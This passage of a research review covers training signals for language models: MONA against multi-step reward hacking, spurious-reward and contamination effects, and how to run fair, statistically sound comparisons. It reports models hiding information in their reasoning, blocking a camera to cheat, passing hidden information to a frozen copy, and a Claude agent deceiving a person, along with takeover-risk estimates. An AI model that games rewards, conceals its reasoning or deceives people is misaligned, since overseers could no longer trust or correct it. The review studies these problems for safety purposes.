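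A mistake in one run suggests that the penalty didn't cause the concealment here. The team accidentally reversed the penalty, so the model was rewarded for mentioning nationality, and it still hid the information. The team thinks the model was already disinclined to mention nationality before training.

In the third environment, a small grid, the agent was supposed to push one box into a hole but could earn more reward by blocking a camera and pushing in two. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports, from the original team's published data, that the agent cheated in 91.5% of cases after ordinary training and behaved as intended in 7.7%. With MONA, it cheated in 0% of cases and behaved as intended in 99.9%.

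MONA's protection depends on how the overseer forms its estimate. In another version of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues let a frozen copy of the model finish the task and used the result as the approval for the first step. The model then learned to pass information about nationality to the frozen copy, so the cheating returned even though training was still short-sighted.

### What MONA costs

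A model trained with MONA will almost always earn less measured reward than one trained in the ordinary way. Some of the difference is reward that the ordinary model gets by cheating, but some may come from good plans that the overseer doesn't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol, which expert players first took for a mistake. MONA would be unlikely to teach such a move, because the move's value became clear only later in the game. The team doesn't recommend MONA for current systems and proposes more monitoring first. They see MONA as preparation for models whose plans people can no longer evaluate.

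A practical overseer may also be much worse than the ideal one. Heath replaced the exact approval in the camera task with a trained classifier. The best version never cheated, but it still wasn't very useful, showing the intended behaviour only 11.9% of the time. It trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so the low score may reflect too little training as well as a weak overseer.

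MONA also doesn't prevent cheats that take only one step, such as flattering the user. The overseer has to catch these, so Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to make each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately.

### Christiano's warning about training for high scores

In Toronto in November 2026, Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, raised the much broader concern that training rewards models for high scores instead of teaching them to help people, and that models are learning to game the grading (Field, 2026, *Sock puppets*). His example was a safety test in which a Claude agent deceived a person who stood in the way of its task.

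Christiano sees a high risk that AI systems will take control from humans within three years. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he puts the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) summarises his view that fixing reward hacks and building better graders should help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

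The experiments above support the premise that a model can score well in ways its developers don't want. They aren't enough to estimate the chance of a takeover, which also depends on what future models can do and how people respond.

Some recent evidence is more reassuring. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated Apollo Research and OpenAI's test of whether RLVR makes a model care about pleasing its grader, and didn't find the effect in Olmo 3. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. But the Olmo result concerns one model family, and a low cheating rate is reassuring only if the test can detect cheats that a model doesn't mention.

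### Which kinds of step feedback share the risk

The two most important features of a training signal here are whether a model can raise its reward by hiding something in its reasoning and whether an early step can earn credit for setting up cheating later.

| Training signal | Reward for hiding a cheat in the reasoning | Credit for setting up a later cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | None directly | Yes |
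| Final answer and a penalty on suspicious reasoning | Yes | Yes |
| Final answer and a process reward model | If the model's scores fall when it admits the cheat | Yes, if later rewards count |
| Success rate of continuations from each step | None directly | Yes |
| MONA, with approval that ignores outcomes | If the overseer reads the reasoning and marks it down | No |

Process reward models (PRMs) share the first risk because they score the text of the reasoning. A PRM may not be designed to detect cheating, but a policy can still gain reward by writing fewer claims that the PRM could mark as wrong, as happened when policies exploited PRMs with nearly empty answers. Step scores based on continuations, as in VinePPO and Math-Shepherd, don't judge the text, but they measure how likely a step is to lead to reward, so they also favour steps that help the model cheat later. The loan experiment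 with the frozen copy used the same kind of score.

Self-distillation can also discourage expressions of doubt, so the student may sound more certain than its own chance of being right justifies.

Developers can reduce the pressure on a model to hide its reasoning by scoring only its actions and final explanation, and leaving the earlier reasoning unscored for monitors to read. This doesn't guarantee honest reasoning, since the KL penalty and the training of the final explanation can still affect it. Where a program can check every step, as in a Lean proof, it rejects a false step however convincing the step looks. But the program checks only the proof of the formal statement it receives, so someone still has to make sure that this statement matches the original problem.

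## What a fair comparison of training methods has to control

Most gains in these trials are only a few points, and a gap that small can appear even when neither method is better. The starting model may improve under almost any reward, its score before training may be understated, or the difference may be noise. A method can also win because it used more compute or because training stopped at a convenient point. Researchers have found most of these faults in published work.

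### Rewards from a coin flip

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on several rewards, including one assigned to each rollout by coin flip, regardless of its answer. The model scored 49.4% on MATH500 before training.

| What earned the reward | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | +29.1 |
| The starting model's most common answer | +27.1 |
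| A particular wrong answer | +24.1 |
| A coin flip | +21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | +13.8 |

Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed flat or got worse when they were rewarded at random or for wrong answers. A team that tests a new reward only on Qwen could therefore credit that reward with a gain that random rewards would also have produced.

Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping in GRPO. Random rewards push a token's probability up and down equally often. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, once a token that began at 50% rises above 60%, clipping cancels further upward pushes but not downward ones, so the probability tends to fall back. A token that began at 85% would have to pass 102%, which is impossible, so clipping can cancel only downward pushes. This strengthens habits the model already has. Qwen2.5-Math, for example, often writes Python code in its working, although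 it can't run the code. The share of answers with code rose from 65% to over 90%, and these answers were correct much more often than the rest.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proposed contamination as an explanation in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, meaning that the test problems were in the pretraining data. They showed models the first 60% of each MATH500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the remaining text word for word in 54.6% of cases, and Llama-3.1-8B in 3.8%. On a benchmark released after the Qwen model, both rates were zero. They then trained on newly generated arithmetic problems. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, random rewards gave no reliable gain, and inverted rewards ruined its performance.

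In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) traced the trained Qwen model's recall of memorised answers to a few middle layers. They could raise or lower the model's reliance on contaminated data by strengthening or weakening particular neurons in those layers. They found no such mechanism in Llama or OLMo.

Contamination can't explain every case. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, also found gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, and calculated that the clipping effect is too weak for a model to learn from directly. They suggest that random rewards harm accurate models less because those models write fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance.

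*Probe with Participation Trophies* tested that idea by training two OLMo-2 checkpoints on identical rollouts with identical random rewards. One checkpoint came from the end of pretraining and the other from just after mid-training began. On newly generated problems, the later checkpoint gained 4.5 points on average with one set of rollouts and 13.7 with another, while the earlier one gained 0.6 and 2.9. Since both trained on the same rollouts, the difference must come from something in the starting model rather than from rollout quality.

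Random updates may strengthen whatever a model already tends to do, which helps if those tendencies lead to correct answers. Qwen2.5-Math's tendencies on MATH500 include recalling the answer.

The OLMo experiments also show why a comparison of two methods needs to start both from the same model, not just from models with the same score. Two checkpoints both started at 3.5%, but in their best runs with correct rewards, one reached 8.5% and the other 55%.

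The final version of *Spurious Rewards*, published in 2026, recommends testing several model families and including a meaningless reward as a control. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (Gorbett and Shirazi, 2026) did both. Its reward is the probability that a second model assigns to a response. Judges preferred the trained model to the starting model in up to 70% of comparisons when the second model had its learned weights, and in 55.8% when its weights were random. Some of the gain over an even split therefore didn't depend on what the second model had learned.

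### Starting scores that are too low

A gain also looks larger than it is if the starting model's reported score is too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in seven widely shared reinforcement learning papers with official or standardised results for the same models. Most of the papers had substantially understated the starting scores. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored below its starting model's correct score. Some of the official evaluations included worked examples in the prompt, which makes the comparison slightly unfair, but a trained model should at least beat adding examples to the prompt, which needs no training.

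Prompts explain part of the problem. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's official chat template sharply lowers the scores of its pretrained models, which had never learned to use it. Much of the apparent gain from training then comes from learning the template. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a companion page by the team that tested random rewards, reports that an irrelevant prompt, without any training, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt. Training with coin-flip rewards added only slightly more.

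A fair comparison also has to control for the answer checker. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites an audit in which four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of correct answers written in a different form from the answer key. If the starting model writes 0.5 and the checker accepts only 1/2, training can raise the model's score just by changing how it writes fractions.

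### How many problems a 3-point gain needs

If a model has a 50% chance of solving each of $n$ problems, the standard error of its score is $\sqrt{0.25/n}$. For the 30 problems of an AIME benchmark, this is about 9 points. Comparing two such scores doubles the variance, so the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{0.5/n}$. For a 3-point gap to equal two standard errors, this has to be 1.5 points:

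$$n = \frac{0.5}{0.015^2} \approx 2{,}200$$

problems for each model, if the two scores are independent and each model makes one attempt per problem.

Two changes greatly reduce this number. A *paired test* gives both models the same problems and analyses the difference on each one, which removes the variation caused by some problems being harder than others. Repeated sampling averages several attempts at each problem, which reduces the effect of luck. Suppose the starting model solves half of the problems 80% of the time and the other half 20% of the time, and training raises the solve rate by 3 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points across problems. A paired test then needs about 1,400 problems with one attempt each, but only about 130 with 16 attempts each.

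More attempts per problem don't make up for having few problems. With 30 problems of this kind, making 16 attempts at each instead of one cuts the standard error of a model's score on those 30 from 7.3 to 1.8 points. But when the score is used to estimate how well the model does on similar problems, the standard error only falls from 9.1 to 5.8, because another set of 30 might be easier or harder.

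Published results vary about as much as we would expect from these figures. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested nine models 20 times each and found that scores on small benchmarks could vary by up to 15 points with the random seed. Changing the hardware moved one model's AIME 2024 score by up to 8 points. The reported gains from several reinforcement learning methods on a 1.5-billion-parameter model all fell within the starting model's variation. The team recommends averaging at least ten runs of a test.

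A model's average score can change between evaluations even when each problem is attempted several times. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B averaged 20.4%, 21.7% and 27.1% in three evaluations on the same 30 contest problems, with eight attempts per problem each time. Its average over four such contests varied by only 1.3 points.

### Repeating the training

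Even a precise test of two trained models can't establish which training method is better, because a second training run with a different order of problems and different rollouts might reverse the result. In the OLMo experiment with random rewards, one of the 16 runs rose from 13.5% to 80.0%, although the average gain across all 16 was 4.5 points. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that changing only the seed when fine-tuning a 35-billion-parameter model made more difference than any change it tested to the data or recipe.

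*What Broke & Why* gives a formula for the number of runs per method:

$$n = \frac{2\,(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the gain to detect and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the final score across training runs. For a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real gain, $(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)^2 \approx 7.85$. If $\sigma$ is 5 points, detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 runs per method, and detecting a 3-point gain takes 44. The variation between problems or between checkpoints of one run is not a substitute for $\sigma$.

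Few teams can do 44 runs, but matching runs by seed can help. *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* (2026) compared a new method with DAPO seed by seed, using the same three training seeds for both. The new method led by 3.2, 3.7 and 2.5 points, so the 95% confidence interval for its average lead on the paper's benchmarks is 1.6 to 4.7 points.

The result of a comparison can also depend on the measure. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) compared a variant of GRPO with the original on AIME problems. At pass@1, the variant scored higher with one seed and lower with two, by at most a point each time, so a single run could have supported either conclusion. At pass@256, it scored higher with all three seeds, by 2.3 to 4.4 points.

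### Counting all the compute

Papers often compare methods after the same number of updates, but one update can take several times as much compute as another. The total number of rollouts is the number of problems per update times rollouts per problem times updates. The main runs by Cheng and colleagues at Berkeley used $512 \times 16 \times 200$, or about 1.6 million rollouts. Discarded rollouts also count, so if the software replaces unanimous groups and three quarters of the groups are unanimous, the same 200 updates need about 6.6 million rollouts.

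The next table estimates the compute for one problem with eight rollouts. One unit is the compute needed to train on one rollout. Generating a rollout takes 8 units, which is within Lambert's range for Olmo 3, and reading one takes a third of a unit. A model ten times as large needs ten times as much compute per token.

| Training signal | Generating | Reading | Training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
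| Outcome reward | 64 | 0 | 8 | 72 |
| Scores from a process reward model of the same size | 64 | 3 | 8 | 75 |
| Token probabilities from a teacher ten times as large | 64 | 27 | 8 | 99 |
| Four continuations from the midpoint of each rollout | 192 | 0 | 8 | 200 |
| Short critiques from a model ten times as large, then second attempts | 192 | 30 | 16 | 238 |

The critiques in the last row are a tenth as long as a rollout. The method with continuations saves compute only if it reaches the same score in less than 36% as many updates. If it needs half as many, it still uses 39% more compute.

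These are rough estimates, and the measured slowdown can be smaller, as it was with VinePPO. A fair comparison therefore also reports GPU-hours on the same machines.

Some costs come before training starts. If $m$ runs share a process reward model, a teacher or a set of labels, and each run makes $U$ updates, the cost per run is

$$C = \frac{C_{\text{once}}}{m} + U\,C_{\text{update}}.$$

A team that trains only one model should count all of $C_{\text{once}}$ toward that model. Human labels have no natural equivalent in GPU-hours, so a study should report the hours of labeling work separately. It should also count failed runs and give each method the same amount of tuning.

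### When to stop

Stopping early favours a method that learns fast and then levels off. Suppose method A gains $10(1 - e^{-u/50})$ points after $u$ updates and method B gains $20(1 - e^{-u/200})$.

| Updates | Gain with A | Gain with B |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 8.0 | 6.6 |
| 200 | 9.8 | 12.6 |
| 800 | 10.0 | 19.6 |

B overtakes A after about 122 updates. In their audit, Adhinarta and colleagues found a real case where self-distillation led at 80 updates but GRPO later overtook it on two of the three models. Fitting a curve to the first 80 updates cannot replace a longer run, because early gains predict the ceiling poorly.

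The choice of checkpoint can also create an apparent gain. *Learning Beyond What You Sample* (2026) tested every model every five updates and reported each one's best checkpoint. Using the same rule for all methods is fairer than choosing by eye, but the best of many noisy scores is too high on average. If 40 checkpoints were equally good and their scores had independent errors with a standard deviation of 1.8 points, the best score would average about 4 points above the true one. Choosing the checkpoint on one set of problems and reporting its score on another avoids this bias.

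### A protocol for choosing a training signal

The following design would give outcome rewards, step rewards, finer credit assignment and feedback in words an equal chance.

1. Use at least three model families, including one with public pretraining data. Before training, find the best prompt and answer format for each model, and use one checker throughout. Also train each model with random rewards.
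2. Train on problems with a wide range of difficulty. Test on newly generated problems and on contests held after the models' pretraining, and keep every test problem out of training.
3. Give every method the same total compute, including its share of any one-off costs. Outcome rewards get whatever the other methods use for scoring, continuations or critiques, in the form of extra rollouts.
4. Continue until a doubling of compute adds less than a point for every method, and publish the whole curve. If the budget runs out first, limit the conclusion to that budget.
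5. Repeat each run with at least three matched seeds, and add more if the differences between seeds are large compared with the gain.
6. Measure pass@1 with at least 16 attempts per problem and pass@k up to about 1,000, and publish the success rate for each problem. Test domains that were not in the training data, and check whether the written reasoning affects the answer and mentions any shortcuts.

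Each method also needs a control that removes the information it is supposed to use.

| Training signal | Result that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Outcome rewards | With the extra rollouts, they match or beat the others on new problems at the largest budget |
| Step rewards | They raise success on problems where nearly every rollout fails, and accuracy keeps rising along with the step scores |
| Finer credit assignment | It beats the extra rollouts, its lead grows with the length of the task, and the lead disappears when the credits are shuffled within each rollout |
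| Feedback in words | It beats both a bare pass-or-fail message and feedback on a different problem, without lowering accuracy in other domains |

If the critic that writes the feedback is larger than the student, another run with a critic the same size as the student would show how much of the gain comes from distillation.

There may be no method that is best for every use. If one method has the best pass@1 and another the best pass@1,000, the first suits a chatbot that answers once, and the second suits a search for proofs, where a program can pick out the correct attempt. A higher score would not be enough reason to choose a method whose models more often hide that they took shortcuts.

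Four methods, three families and three seeds make 36 runs. If each is as large as the Berkeley runs, the total is about 59 million rollouts, not counting the random-reward controls or the longer training in step 4. A team with less compute could use smaller models to rule out methods that fail their own control, then run the full comparison on the rest.
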